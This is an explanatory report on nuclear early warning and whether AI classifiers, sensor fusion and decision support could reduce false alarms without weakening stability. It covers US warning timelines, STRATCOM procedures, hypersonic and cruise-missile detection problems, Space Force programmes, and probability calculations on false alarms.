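# Can AI Improve Nuclear Early Warning Without Adding New Dangers?

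## What does nuclear early warning do, and what does stability mean?

Nuclear early warning is the part of a country's defences that detects a possible nuclear attack and reports it to the leaders who would have to respond. It consists of sensors (mainly satellites and radars), the computers that process their signals, the staff who judge what the signals mean, and the procedures they follow. It is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which leaders receive warning, decide, and send orders to nuclear forces. By some estimates, American NC3 comprises more than 200 ground, air and space systems, most of which also serve conventional forces (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025, *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*).

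A warning system can fail in two ways. It can raise a false alarm, reporting an attack when there is none, or it can miss a real attack. If engineers set the system to report faint signals, it misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms. A stricter threshold has the opposite effect. Nuclear planners cannot accept either error. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes their standard as the "always/never rule": the weapons must always work as the president orders, and never without that order.

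### From the plume to the president

Most of what outsiders know about warning procedures concerns the United States. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives the fullest public timetable, which covers an attack by Russian missiles. Bruce Blair was a missile launch officer before he became a scholar of nuclear command.

A ballistic missile burns its engines for the first four to seven minutes of flight, and infrared satellites can detect the hot exhaust plume. In Blair's timetable, they do so about one minute after launch. He adds that a stealthy cruise missile fired from a submarine near the coast would probably escape detection. The satellites send their data at once to several command centres. The two most important here are NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America, and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for US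 nuclear forces. Their warning teams have about three minutes to report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles threaten North America.

If the answer is medium or high, officers notify the president and dial advisers into a conference between minutes 4 and 9. The STRATCOM commander then takes about a minute to describe the threat, explain the response options and their consequences, and recommend an option. Between minutes 10 and 15, ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight, the teams confirm the attack, and computers update the predicted targets. The president has until about minute 17 to choose. Checking the president's identity takes half a minute, sending the order takes about two minutes, and authenticating it at the missile bases takes about two more. American land-based missiles leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27, and Russian warheads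 begin to explode between minutes 27 and 30.

Radar confirmation arrives after the president has heard the options, so the president starts deliberating with only satellite data. Specialists disagree on how long that deliberation could last. Blair's schedule leaves up to seven minutes, though further briefings take up some of that time. Lewis, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, estimates two or three minutes at best, after subtracting the time needed to rule out a false alarm and to launch.

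The time can also be shorter than thirty minutes. Hays gives a range of 15 to 30 minutes for intercontinental attacks and only minutes for missiles launched from submarines or from within the region. Some countries have less time than others because of their geography and equipment. Postol (2022), in *Route to Armageddon*, estimates that Russian leaders would have seven to eight minutes of radar warning against American submarine-launched missiles, a quarter to a third of what American leaders have.

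Much of the chain consists of people talking by telephone. *Defensive Watch*, a 1985 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, described the routine at the time. Every detected foreign launch set off a Missile Display Conference between the Pentagon, NORAD and the bomber and missile command, in which the NORAD director quickly told the others whether the launch threatened North America. If he could not dismiss the launch, a Threat Assessment Conference followed. Signs of a real attack led to a Missile Attack Conference with the president on the line. Hays outlines a similar sequence for today. Events rarely get past the first conference, and a 1985 tabulation lists only six that reached a Threat Assessment Conference.

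Presidents have rarely practiced their part in the highest level of the warning process. In October 1977 Jimmy Carter became the first to take part in a simulated Missile Attack Conference, according to documents and recollections compiled by the National Security Archive (2024), a research group that collects declassified records. His deputy national security adviser remembered that more than twenty people were on the line, and that Carter asked how he could take advice from people he mostly did not know. The planners had chosen an attack by land-based missiles because a submarine attack would have left no time to talk. In its public handbook, the U.S. Department of Defense expects the president to weigh senior advisers' recommendations during the conference, but Blair notes that advisers sometimes fail to join in time, and that those who do join only listen unless the president asks them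 to speak.

### The rules for warning staff

The detailed rules behind this sequence are mostly secret, but one set is partly public. In September 2011 STRATCOM issued Strategic Instruction 534-16, on missile warning and the detection of nuclear explosions, and in 2018 it released a redacted copy to the Nautilus Institute, a research organisation. The institute's director, Peter Hayes (not the Peter Hays quoted above), went through the 111-page instruction point by point in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (2026). He cautions that newer rules may have superseded it and that much of the equipment has probably changed, but he thinks the basic design still holds.

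The instruction divides warning into three roles. *Detection* means picking out a missile launch or nuclear explosion from known satellites and from background noise such as the aurora, solar glare and radio interference. *Discrimination* means analysing the event's location, heading and other characteristics to decide whether it threatens the United States or its interests. *Notification* means sending the result to the command centres, by data link or voice, so that they know who launched what, when and from where. A test missile flying away from North America should therefore be detected but not judged a threat. STRATCOM acknowledges that operators can adjust how many anomalous reports each role produces, but that the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated".

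The main protection against such reports is dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor using different physics must confirm a warning. These are usually infrared satellites, which detect heat, and radars, which detect reflected radio waves. Sunlight glinting off a cloud may trigger an infrared sensor but gives a radar nothing to track. Suppose each kind of sensor wrongly signals an attack on one day in a thousand. If their errors are independent, both will do so on the same day only once in a million days. But a common-cause error, a single fault that affects both sensors at once, can bring the odds of a joint false alarm close to one in a thousand. The rule also makes real attacks harder to confirm. If each sensor independently catches 95% of real attacks, both together confirm only about 90%.

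Coverage by both kinds of sensor is also less complete than one might expect from the rule. Staff rate an infrared or radar system green if it covers at least 75% of the area from which a threat might come.

The sharpest contrast in the instruction is between strategic warning, which concerns nuclear attack on the United States and goes to the president, and theatre warning, which alerts forces in a region such as the Middle East to shorter-range missiles. Troops targeted by a short-range missile may have only a few minutes to take shelter, and sheltering unnecessarily does them little harm. Theatre commanders have therefore adopted what STRATCOM calls "assured" warning, in which they ask for reports as fast as possible and accept "the increased likelihood of false event reports". Under the instruction, strategic warning information must be timely, accurate, continuous and unambiguous, with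 "little room for error".

Hayes doubts that the two can stay apart. The same satellites and ground stations feed both, so a fault or a bad report in one could spread to the other. Some safeguards are also relaxed when they would matter most. In peacetime, a theatre operator must take two separate actions to release a missile report, but in a crisis the site commander may reduce that to one. Hayes is also scathing about the word "unambiguous", because information in a crisis is usually degraded, and a procedure that assumes it will be clear may mislead the people who follow it. The volume of events has grown as well. Staff at the main US satellite warning base see six to twenty missiles in an uneventful shift, but recent wars have produced hundreds in a day.

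### What leaders can do with a warning

How much a false alarm matters depends on what leaders plan to do when a warning comes. Launch on warning means launching a retaliatory strike after an attack is detected but before it lands. The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate afterwards. (The vocabulary is unsettled. Lewis uses "launch under attack" for a launch before the enemy's missiles arrive, whereas Hays uses the same phrase for a launch after the first explosions. "Launch on warning" here always means before.)

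The case for launch on warning is that missiles in fixed silos, bombers on the ground and command posts may not survive a first strike, so a president who waits may have much less left to launch. According to the National Security Archive, infrared satellites made the option more practical in the early 1970s, though even then some officials worried about a false warning. Records the archive published in 2019 show that insiders criticised the policy for decades while successive administrations kept it. The United States officially leaves open whether it would launch on warning, to keep adversaries guessing. Proposals to give up launch on warning therefore compete directly with proposals to improve the warning.

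A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Submarines at sea are the most survivable part of the American capability, though commanders may struggle to reach them in wartime. Retaliation also requires someone to survive to give the order and a channel to survive to carry it. For this reason, the Institute for Security and Technology, in its primer *The United States Nuclear Command Control and Communications NC3 Operations* (2026), credits reliable NC3 with helping to dissuade an enemy from striking.

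### Two kinds of stability

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first or to race to build more weapons. One of these incentives can be absent while the other is present.

Crisis stability concerns the incentive to strike first. It is high when each side expects that the other could still retaliate, so neither gains by going first or fears losing its forces by waiting. A possible example of weak crisis stability comes from July 1961, when American military and intelligence chiefs briefed President John F. Kennedy on plans for a surprise attack on the Soviet Union. According to The American Prospect (1994), which published a memorandum of the meeting, some of those present believed that American missile superiority would open a window for a successful first strike in late 1963. That interpretation rests largely on a single document,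 and no strike followed. But if one side thinks it has such a window, the other has reason to launch at the first sign of trouble.

Arms-race stability is high when neither side sees a need to answer the other's forces by building more of its own. It was low in 1969, when the United States redesigned a planned missile defence system, renamed Safeguard, to protect its missile silos. NORAD's historical summary for that year attributes the redesign to the growing threat that Soviet missiles posed to the American ability to retaliate. Defences can in turn worry an opponent who depends on his missiles getting through, and give him a reason to build more.

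Early warning affects both kinds of stability. A leader who trusts the warning system has less reason to fear a surprise attack or to launch early. But a rival may worry about what else the same sensors can detect.

### Three things called AI

Debates about AI in early warning often run together three technologies that work differently and have very different records.

The oldest of these is rule-based automation, in which programmers specify in advance what the computer should do with each input. The United States has used it for warning since the Cold War, when its SAGE network (the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), begun in the early 1950s, helped track Soviet bombers. In a simple example from the STRATCOM instruction, each sensor report travels to the processing centre by both a fast link and a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack, and a program deletes the second copy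 so that nobody counts one missile twice. An engineer can read such a rule and work out what it will do, although a long chain of rules can still produce unexpected results.

A machine-learning classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories after training on examples. Training adjusts a large number of internal values until the program's answers match the examples, so nobody has to write the sorting rules by hand. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a classifier that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is likely to be a missile, and is meant to reduce the number of false tracks. Related methods can support sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one picture of what is happening.

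Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, train on vast amounts of text and produce text in reply. Developers also use them to build agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal, such as searching databases and drafting a report. In NC3 they would fit most naturally in decision support, where software summarises information, predicts reactions or suggests options to a human who decides. Saltini and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have both worked with American nuclear weapons laboratories or the agency that oversees them. Anthropic's project assessed how its models perform on nuclear questions and what risks they pose. Those projects took place in research settings and are not evidence that a chatbot is part of the warning chain.

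It is hard for outsiders to establish how far any of this has gone. General Anthony Cotton, then STRATCOM's commander, told Congress in 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", with a human in the loop for every action critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use. Saltini and colleagues infer from such statements that integration is probably under way, chiefly in strategic warning and decision support, and Hayes assumes the same of the modernised warning system. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), states flatly that integration has begun and that the safety frameworks to manage it have not caught up. These statements don't establish which of the three technologies does which job. This matters because a good result for a missile-track classifier, for example,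 is very little help in deciding whether a language model should summarise the evidence for a president.

### The question

The question is whether adding AI at a given point lowers the total probability of nuclear use compared with the present system.

The comparison is with the existing system, including its ageing equipment, crowded conference calls and few minutes for a decision, not with a flawless one. Where the software is used matters because software that filters satellite data can fail in different ways from software that ranks a president's options. The probability has to be the total for the whole system because an improvement in one part can cause harm in another.

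A rough formula illustrates this last point. Let F be the number of false alarms per year that reach a leader who could launch, L the chance that the leader launches on any one of them, and D the yearly chance that nuclear use begins in any other way, including a deliberate first strike. When these numbers are small, the total yearly probability of nuclear use is about F × L + D. Suppose a classifier halves F, but leaders come to trust the improved system so much that they are three times as likely to launch on a false alarm that still reaches them. Then F × L rises by 50%, and accidental war becomes more likely despite the better software.

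Advocates and critics tend to focus on different terms. Agahi's examples of benefit, such as recognising a faulty sensor or comparing a suspected launch with known missile signatures, would mostly reduce F. Hays suggests that clearer data could leave time for longer consultation among more people, which ought to reduce L. The Institute for Defense Analyses, in a study of presidential decision time, likewise proposed better sensors and decision-support tools to relieve the time pressure. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, expect the opposite effect, because AI could bury decision-makers in information, amplify their blind spots and speed up an escalating crisis. Missed attacks affect D, since an enemy who expects to arrive unseen has less to fear from retaliation. Rivals' reactions also affect D, because rivals may decide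 that a country able to detect more of their forces can also destroy more of them.

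## Which new threats are hard to detect, and what can AI add?

Engineers built most of the American warning system to detect ballistic missiles. These are fairly easy to follow because their powerful boosters make the launch bright in the infrared and their path is then predictable, according to *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress. Newer weapons lack one or both of these traits, and some target the sensors.

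### What defeats the older sensors

A hypersonic glide vehicle rides a rocket to high altitude, separates, and glides through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. Satellites still detect the booster, so the first alert comes as early as it would for a ballistic missile. Tracking becomes harder after the booster burns out, because the glider, though heated by friction with the air, is much dimmer than a rocket plume and can change course. If it turns steadily at twice the force of gravity, it will be about 1 kilometre off its straight-line path after ten seconds and 36 kilometres off after a minute. Warning staff may therefore know that a weapon is coming but not where it is going.

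Gliders also fly much lower than ballistic warheads, and an ordinary ground radar can't detect anything below its horizon. The figures in this table are rough estimates based on the Earth's curvature, for a radar on a 30-metre mast at the target.

| Object | Altitude | Speed | Distance at which the radar can first detect it | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic warhead | 1,000 km | 5.5 km/s | 3,400 km | 10 minutes |
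| Weapon in low orbit | 150 km | 7.8 km/s | 1,400 km | 3 minutes |
| Hypersonic glider | 50 km | 4 km/s | 800 km | 3 minutes |
| Cruise missile | 50 m | 0.24 km/s | 45 km | 3 minutes |

Real warning radars are usually well forward of the targets, so they give more time than this. In Blair's timetable, American radars pick up Russian missiles at least 12 minutes before the first explosions. But the comparison suggests a glider could cut radar warning time by about two thirds, and by more if it flies around the forward radars. Radar normally provides the second confirmation under dual phenomenology, so a president could have a satellite report of a launch and almost no time for radar to confirm it.

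A low-flying cruise missile can evade both satellites and radar. Its small jet engine produces no large plume for a satellite to detect, and it stays below the radar horizon until the last few minutes. Blair thought a stealthy missile fired from a submarine near the coast would probably arrive with no warning at all. But cruise missiles are slow. One takes about an hour and three quarters to fly 1,500 kilometres, so a sensor that detected it early would add more warning time than any improvement against ballistic missiles could.

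A weapon that approaches through orbit looks at first like a satellite launch. It can arrive from any direction, and its target becomes clear only when it brakes to leave orbit, a few minutes before impact. From 1969 to 1983, the Soviet Union deployed rockets that could send a warhead over the South Pole, while the American radars faced north.

Small drones launched near a base give no useful launch signal, and their radar reflections resemble those of birds, which radar operators normally filter out. In June 2025 Ukraine launched drones from lorries parked near several Russian air bases and hit bombers on the ground. A drone launched five kilometres away and flying at 20 metres a second arrives in about four minutes. Bombers and warning radars are fragile, so even the small explosive charge it carries can damage them.

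The last threat is an attack on the warning satellites. Most of them sit in geosynchronous orbit, about 22,000 miles up, where each stays above the same part of the Earth. GAO notes that they are few, valuable and in predictable places, and that China is developing lasers or similar weapons, electronic warfare and other means of attacking satellites. The fleet also shrank in September, when the Space Force retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). The program's successor, the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), consists of ten satellites and sensors mounted on other satellites. If an enemy blinded them, the first sign of a ballistic attack would come from radar, nine to fourteen minutes later on Blair's timetable. Staff would also have to work out whether a silent satellite had failed or been attacked.

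Software can't find a missile whose signal never reaches a sensor. Detecting cruise missiles below the horizon, or making up for a lost satellite, requires more sensors in more places, and AI can only help staff manage what those sensors collect. AI can help more when a signal does arrive but is faint, irregular or buried in other signals.

### From infrared frames to a track

The Pentagon's Space Development Agency (SDA), founded in 2019, is building a network of several hundred satellites in low orbit, partly to track hypersonic weapons. The network's design is the best public example of how a modern tracking pipeline works.

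The pipeline begins with raw frames, the images a satellite repeatedly makes as its grid of detectors converts infrared radiation into electrical signals. The light that reaches a lens falls with the square of the distance, so a satellite 1,000 kilometres above a glider receives over a thousand times as much of the glider's light per square centimetre of lens as a geosynchronous satellite does.

Next, a program removes the background. In images from geosynchronous orbit, the Earth hardly moves, so the program can subtract each pixel's recent average and keep whatever has changed. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes, so clouds, coastlines and sunlit ice move across its view, and the program has to predict the background in each new frame before subtracting it. Engineers can write the prediction program by hand or train a neural network (a model with many adjustable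 internal values) to predict the background from past frames.

Defense officials told GAO that finding targets in heavy clutter is the most uncertain part of the tracking network. The Pentagon's test organisations had similar doubts because infrared warning sensors have historically looked for brighter objects. SDA replied that its contractors had demonstrated their clutter removal several times on a range of targets. GAO calls the clutter-removal software an algorithm but does not say whether it learns from data.

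The third step is to pick out candidate detections. A simple rule flags any pixel with a signal above, say, five times the typical noise, but a dim glider may never reach that threshold. Adding up several frames along the target's path can help. The signal grows in proportion to the number of frames and random noise only with its square root, so adding 16 frames raises a target from 1.5 times the noise to 6 times. This works well for a ballistic missile, whose path is easy to guess, but a manoeuvring weapon soon has too many possible paths to test one by one. A trained model can learn which short patterns of movement are plausible, and this is probably where machine learning can help most in detecting hypersonic weapons.

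The program then links detections into a track. The usual tool is a Kalman filter, which predicts the object's next position, compares the prediction with the next detection, and averages the two, giving more weight to the less uncertain one. For a coasting missile, the filter can base its prediction on gravity. For a glider, engineers can give the filter several models of motion to switch between, or train a model on simulated flights. The simulations then have to represent foreign weapons that few sensors have ever recorded.

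The system then classifies each track. A hand-written rule might reject every track below a certain speed. A trained classifier combines speed, shape, altitude and other features, so it can keep a slow object that otherwise looks like a missile.

One satellite can measure the direction of an object but not its distance. In SDA's design, software on each satellite records the object's position in the image, its movement and its brightness as a two-dimensional track, then sends the track to the ground. Another program on the ground combines tracks from satellites at different angles into a three-dimensional track. This calculation is ordinary geometry and doesn't need machine learning. A learned model is more useful in the preceding step, which is deciding which tracks from different sensors belong to the same object.

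Finally, the system can attach a confidence score to its report. The score is meaningful only if it is calibrated, so that nine in ten tracks scored at 90% turn out to be real missiles. Developers can check this against test launches and small wars, but they have no nuclear attack to check it against.

### The one published test

More sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, as John Stengel of Northrop Grumman told C4ISRNET, a defence technology outlet, in January 2024. Better detection of dim weapons therefore creates more work at later stages of processing. His company's answer is the missile-track classifier that Agahi describes, False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning.

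It is the only American programme covered here with a published performance figure. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), an article for the Space Force, reported that Space Force staff track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. The software compares dozens of features of each track. In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, it could cut false tracks by 80% without discarding any real events.

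That is a good result, but the article does not give the number of real events in the sample, so the evidence may be weaker than it sounds. If the mix was the same as in daily operations, the sample had only about 83 real events. Losing none of 83 is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 3.6%, and a warning system that lost real missiles at that rate would be unacceptable. The Space Force may well have used a sample with a higher share of real events, which would make the evidence stronger.

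The baseline is also puzzling, because the two monthly figures imply five or six real events a month, while Hayes reports that staff at the main satellite warning base see six to twenty missiles in an uneventful shift. Presumably the two counts are based on different definitions of an event.

It is also unclear what happens to a rejected track. Sodders wrote that the software would show operators fewer false events. Stengel told C4ISRNET that it would mark a doubtful track and still show it to an operator, who would decide. Stengel's version protects better against a missed attack but saves less work, because an operator still has to look at every track.

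The project had a small budget of $5.4 million, and the Space Force expected to accept it for operations by early 2025. Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, expected the SBIRS ground stations to start using it that year. Neither the Space Force nor the company appears to have announced that the stations had done so.

### Learning in the ground system

Evidence is firmer that machine learning has entered the warning system through another programme, the Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE). This new ground system processes data from SBIRS and is due to do the same for later satellites. On 23 September 2025 the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado accepted FORGE's second delivery for operations, according to Space Operations Command, the part of the Space Force that runs the warning satellites. The delivery added software for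 processing the satellites' mission data.

The developer, SciTec (2025), announced that the software contains "AI/ML throughout the stack" and detects "more and stealthier threats sooner", but did not say how many more or how much sooner. In its announcement, the Space Force promised greater speed and accuracy, also without numbers, and did not mention AI. SciTec is therefore the only public source for the claim that FORGE uses machine learning and benefits from it, and the company has an interest in making that claim. The claim is plausible, because the Space Force chose SciTec after a year-long competition between prototypes and later accepted its work. But outsiders cannot tell from that acceptance whether the gain came from learned models, better conventional image processing or new computers.

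FORGE is also unfinished. Breaking Defense's *Space Force FORGEing ahead with missile warning ground system* (2025) called it "long-troubled" and reported that the Space Force broke it into smaller pieces in 2023. In April 2025 Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the Space Force, gave SciTec a further $259 million contract for the framework that holds the pieces together. Breaking Defense reported that officials expected the command-and-control part to work fully in 2028.

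### Satellites in orbit without tracks

SDA's low-orbit network, the Proliferated Warfighter Space Architecture, would do the most to improve the data. Its tracking satellites carry the infrared sensors, and its transport satellites relay data by laser and radio. Each tracking satellite lasts about five years, so SDA buys new batches, called tranches, every two years. The Pentagon plans to spend nearly $35 billion on the network through fiscal year 2029. Because the network has many satellites, losing one would do far less harm than losing a geosynchronous satellite.

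GAO found in January 2026 that SDA had demonstrated little of the tracking pipeline. In the first, experimental tranche, an operator had to prompt a satellite to record for ten minutes, and the raw data then took several days to reach the ground. One contractor launched its satellites without the software for on-board processing and uploaded it to the first of them in March 2025, almost two years later. SDA did track a short-range ballistic missile through its flight, but it had not yet shown that it could produce, in orbit or on the ground, tracks timely and accurate enough for use against hypersonic weapons. It will first try to detect a launch without a prompt with the next group of satellites, Tranche 1.

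GAO also thought that SDA was overrating its technology. SDA rated the Tranche 2 satellites as more mature than those of Tranche 1, even though their design was less advanced. Contractors misjudged the work too. Raytheon agreed to build seven extra tracking satellites to cover the Indo-Pacific but asked within a year to withdraw. It had not allowed for situations such as a satellite losing its connection and having to operate without ground control, as it would in a war.

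Officials from three military commands, including STRATCOM, told GAO they had too little insight into how SDA sets its requirements. The Pentagon accepted five of GAO's six recommendations in full and one in part. SDA's director, Gurpartap Sandhoo, defended the pace in Federal News Network's *SDA resumes satellite launches after months-long pause* (2026), arguing that the agency must fix problems as they appear but can't finish one tranche before starting the next.

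Launches since then have not settled the matter. SDA put 42 Tranche 1 transport satellites into orbit in September and October 2025, then stopped launching for nine months. DefenseScoop's *SDA resumes satellite launch campaign following months-long pause, tech issues* (2026) lists the faults, including wrong temperature predictions, trouble contacting ground stations and propulsion system failures. Breaking Defense's *SDA hopes to bring satellite laser links into use* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the agency was at least three months late in demonstrating laser links between the satellites.

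A third batch of 21 satellites launched in July, and Jewett (2026), in *SDA Director Says Constellation's Tranche 1 Checkouts Progressing Faster*, reported that checks on it were progressing faster. A fourth batch, also of transport satellites, launched on 10 October, according to Wall (2026) in *SpaceX launches 21 satellites to orbit for the US military*. By then SDA had launched 84 of the 126 transport satellites in Tranche 1 and none of the 28 tracking satellites. It planned to start launching Tranche 2 in fiscal year 2027 and Tranche 3, which should bring the tracking network to full capability, in 2029.

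A few experimental satellites have demonstrated the hardest step in the pipeline, removing clutter from sensor data collected in low orbit, but it has not been tested in an operational network. Using AI to solve the hypersonic tracking problem is therefore still a plan.

### Joining the data

Combining many kinds of sensor might help with threats that no single sensor handles well, such as cruise missiles and drones. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, is pursuing this through its Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine project. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026), a Defense News report of 11 September, describes software that would combine live video, satellite images, radar, other sensor feeds and secret intelligence reports. Companies had until 24 September to submit proposals, so only the project's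 requirements can be assessed so far.

DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* says existing tools have trouble telling closely spaced objects apart and keeping their models of foreign weapons current. DIU wants results within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably two. American warning teams have about three minutes to assess a launch, so a five-second delay would use little of that time. Each alert must include its reasoning, a confidence score and the origin of its data. Origin matters because software that receives the same radar detection through two channels could mistake it for two independent confirmations.

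DIU leaves open how much humans would do, asking for alerts that can support an analyst who approves each step, a human who supervises and can intervene, or a fully automated process. It also does not specify how a numerical score would translate into the "no, medium or high confidence" that warning teams report. Companies will show their software in an unclassified test environment, which presumably can't contain the most sensitive recordings of foreign missiles.

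Fusion software also needs access to sensor data, preferably raw. Suppose two sensors each report only signals at least five times above the noise, and a dim glider registers at four times the noise in both, so neither reports it. If a program added the two raw signals, the glider would register at about 5.7 times the noise (4 × √2), and the program would detect it. If the sensors' owners share only finished tracks, the fusion software receives no data on the glider and can't detect it, however well trained it is.

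Agencies have reason to withhold raw data, which can reveal how sensitive a sensor is and where it is blind. Bandwidth is also limited, so SDA's satellites will send finished tracks first and raw data only when capacity allows. GAO found that one supplier's contract with its old partner kept it from fully sharing with its new partner what it had learned from the experimental satellites. DIU says only that threat information is "spread across a variety of sources". Public documents show that the data are scattered, but not how often one agency refuses another's request for them. This matters because AI can help reconcile incompatible formats but can't obtain data that an agency refuses to share.

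### Decoys and interceptors

The same tracks can guide interceptors, the missiles that a defender fires at incoming weapons. The United States is planning a national missile defence called Golden Dome, which would link sensors and interceptors on the ground and in orbit.

An interceptor first flies towards the target's position as predicted from the sensor network's data, and it receives corrections on the way. In the last seconds, it has to find the target with its own sensor, the seeker, and steer into it. If the two approach each other at 10 kilometres a second, they get a kilometre closer every tenth of a second, so software has to make the final choice without a human.

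An attacker can release decoys to make it hard to choose which objects to intercept. Space has no air to slow a light balloon, so it travels alongside a heavy warhead. The two may still differ in how fast they cool, how they wobble or how their brightness varies. A classifier can use these differences to estimate the probability that each object is the warhead, and the defender can then assign interceptors to the likeliest ones. With one warhead among ten identical-looking objects, a defender needs ten interceptors to be sure of engaging it. If the classifier rules out seven objects as decoys, the defender needs only three. But if one of those seven was the warhead, no interceptor will engage it. The attacker can also study the features a classifier is likely to use and build decoys that imitate the warhead's, or hide the warhead inside a balloon.

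Public evidence about AI in this role is thin. Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats and More* claims that machine learning helps Aegis, the combat system on many American warships, to distinguish true threats from other tracks. The company's engineers download data from missions, analyse them ashore and send back updated model values. The company gives no error rates. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors* reports that in February 2026 DIU asked industry for cheap sensors and seekers that can tell decoys from real missiles. DIU wanted a demonstration in orbit within two years, but the magazine's account of the request does not mention AI.

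The most ambitious plan is to base interceptors in space. Space Systems Command's *Space Force’s Space Based Interceptor Program to Counter Growing Speed and Maneuverability* reports agreements with twelve companies worth up to $3.2 billion, and a first demonstration in 2028. SciTec, the developer of FORGE's warning software, is one of the twelve. The command writes that defences "must be integrated with Artificial Intelligence" but does not explain what the AI would do.

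Missile defence can tolerate more false alarms than a decision to retaliate can, because firing at a false target wastes an interceptor but does not by itself start a nuclear war. Engineers could reasonably let software fire interceptors on weaker evidence. The space-based programme would test this severely, because it aims to hit some missiles while their engines still burn. An intercontinental missile's engines burn for roughly three to five minutes, and on Blair's timetable the warning teams finish their first assessment about four minutes after launch. To arrive in time, an interceptor would usually have to be fired before the teams had finished, with only satellite data and no radar confirmation of the attack.

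## Can AI reduce false alarms?

Engineers can cut false alarms by raising the threshold for an alarm, but the system then misses more attacks. The case for AI depends on whether a program can distinguish missiles from harmless events more reliably.

### The threshold and the detector

Suppose a program gives harmless events an average score of 0 and missiles an average score of 4, and each set of scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. (These numbers, like those in the calculations below, are invented.) If the program flags every event that scores above 2, it wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless events and misses 2.3% of missiles. Raising the threshold to 3 cuts false alarms to 0.13% of harmless events but increases missed missiles to 16%. Lowering it to 1 swaps those two percentages.

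A better detector moves the two averages further apart. If the program also measures a second feature that is equally informative and independent of the first, the gap grows from 4 to about 5.7 (the square root of 4² + 4²). With the threshold again halfway between the averages, both error rates fall to 0.23%, a tenth of what they were. So a classifier that combines dozens of features can beat a brightness test, although real features overlap and each new one adds less. A developer who advertises fewer false alarms should therefore also report the share of real missiles missed at the same threshold.

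Warning staff have faced this trade-off for decades. After two false alarms in June 1980, the Senate Armed Services Committee asked two of its members, Hart and Goldwater, to investigate. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), they called the balance between sensitivity and overload "a continuing problem". From January 1979 to June 1980, American officers held 3,850 Missile Display Conferences, about seven a day. They called 147 of these to evaluate a possible threat to North America. Four events went on to a Threat Assessment Conference, and none was an attack.

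So people and procedures were already removing nearly all the false alarms. A classifier that did the same sorting earlier would save a lot of work, but it would make accidental war less likely only if it also caught some of the few false alarms they miss.

### How far to believe an alarm

When attacks are very rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Bayes' rule, a theorem about updating probabilities on new evidence, gives the chance that an alarm is real:

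P(attack | alarm) = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the prior, the chance of an attack on a given day before any alarm; d is the chance that the system detects an attack if there is one; and f is the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack.

Suppose the prior probability of an attack on any given day is 1 in 1,000,000, and a warning channel (a sensor with its processing) detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over a million days, we would expect one attack, which the channel would almost certainly detect, and about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 0.1% of alarms would be real. The table applies the same formula to other arrangements.

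| Warning arrangement | Prior | Days with a false alarm | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| One channel, a tenth of the false alarms | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| Two original channels must agree, errors independent | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 49% |
| Two original channels must agree, 1% of false alarms shared | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 91,000 | 8% |
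| Two channels ten times better must agree, 10% of false alarms shared | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| One original channel, in a crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |

Making one channel ten times better raises the chance that its alarm is real from 0.1% to 1%. Adding a second, independent channel of the original quality raises that chance to 49% when both give an alarm, which is the reasoning behind dual phenomenology.

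Even a rare shared fault undoes most of the gain. If it causes 1% of each channel's false alarms, it alone produces a joint false alarm on one day in 100,000, ten times as often as independent errors do.

The fifth row matters most for AI. Each channel has improved tenfold, yet a joint alarm is less credible than one from the older independent pair, because the new channels share a tenth of their false alarms. If the improved channels share more than about 1% of their false alarms, the pair is worse than the one it replaced. Engineers could easily pass that point by using one model to process both satellite and radar data, for instance, or by training two models on the same simulated attacks. Each channel would do better in its own tests, so engineers would notice the problem only if they measured how often both were wrong together.

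The last row shows the same equipment in a crisis, when a prior of 1 in 1,000 gives a single alarm about a 50% chance of being real. Nobody can measure that prior, so two advisers looking at the same screen could reasonably disagree about whether to believe the alarm.

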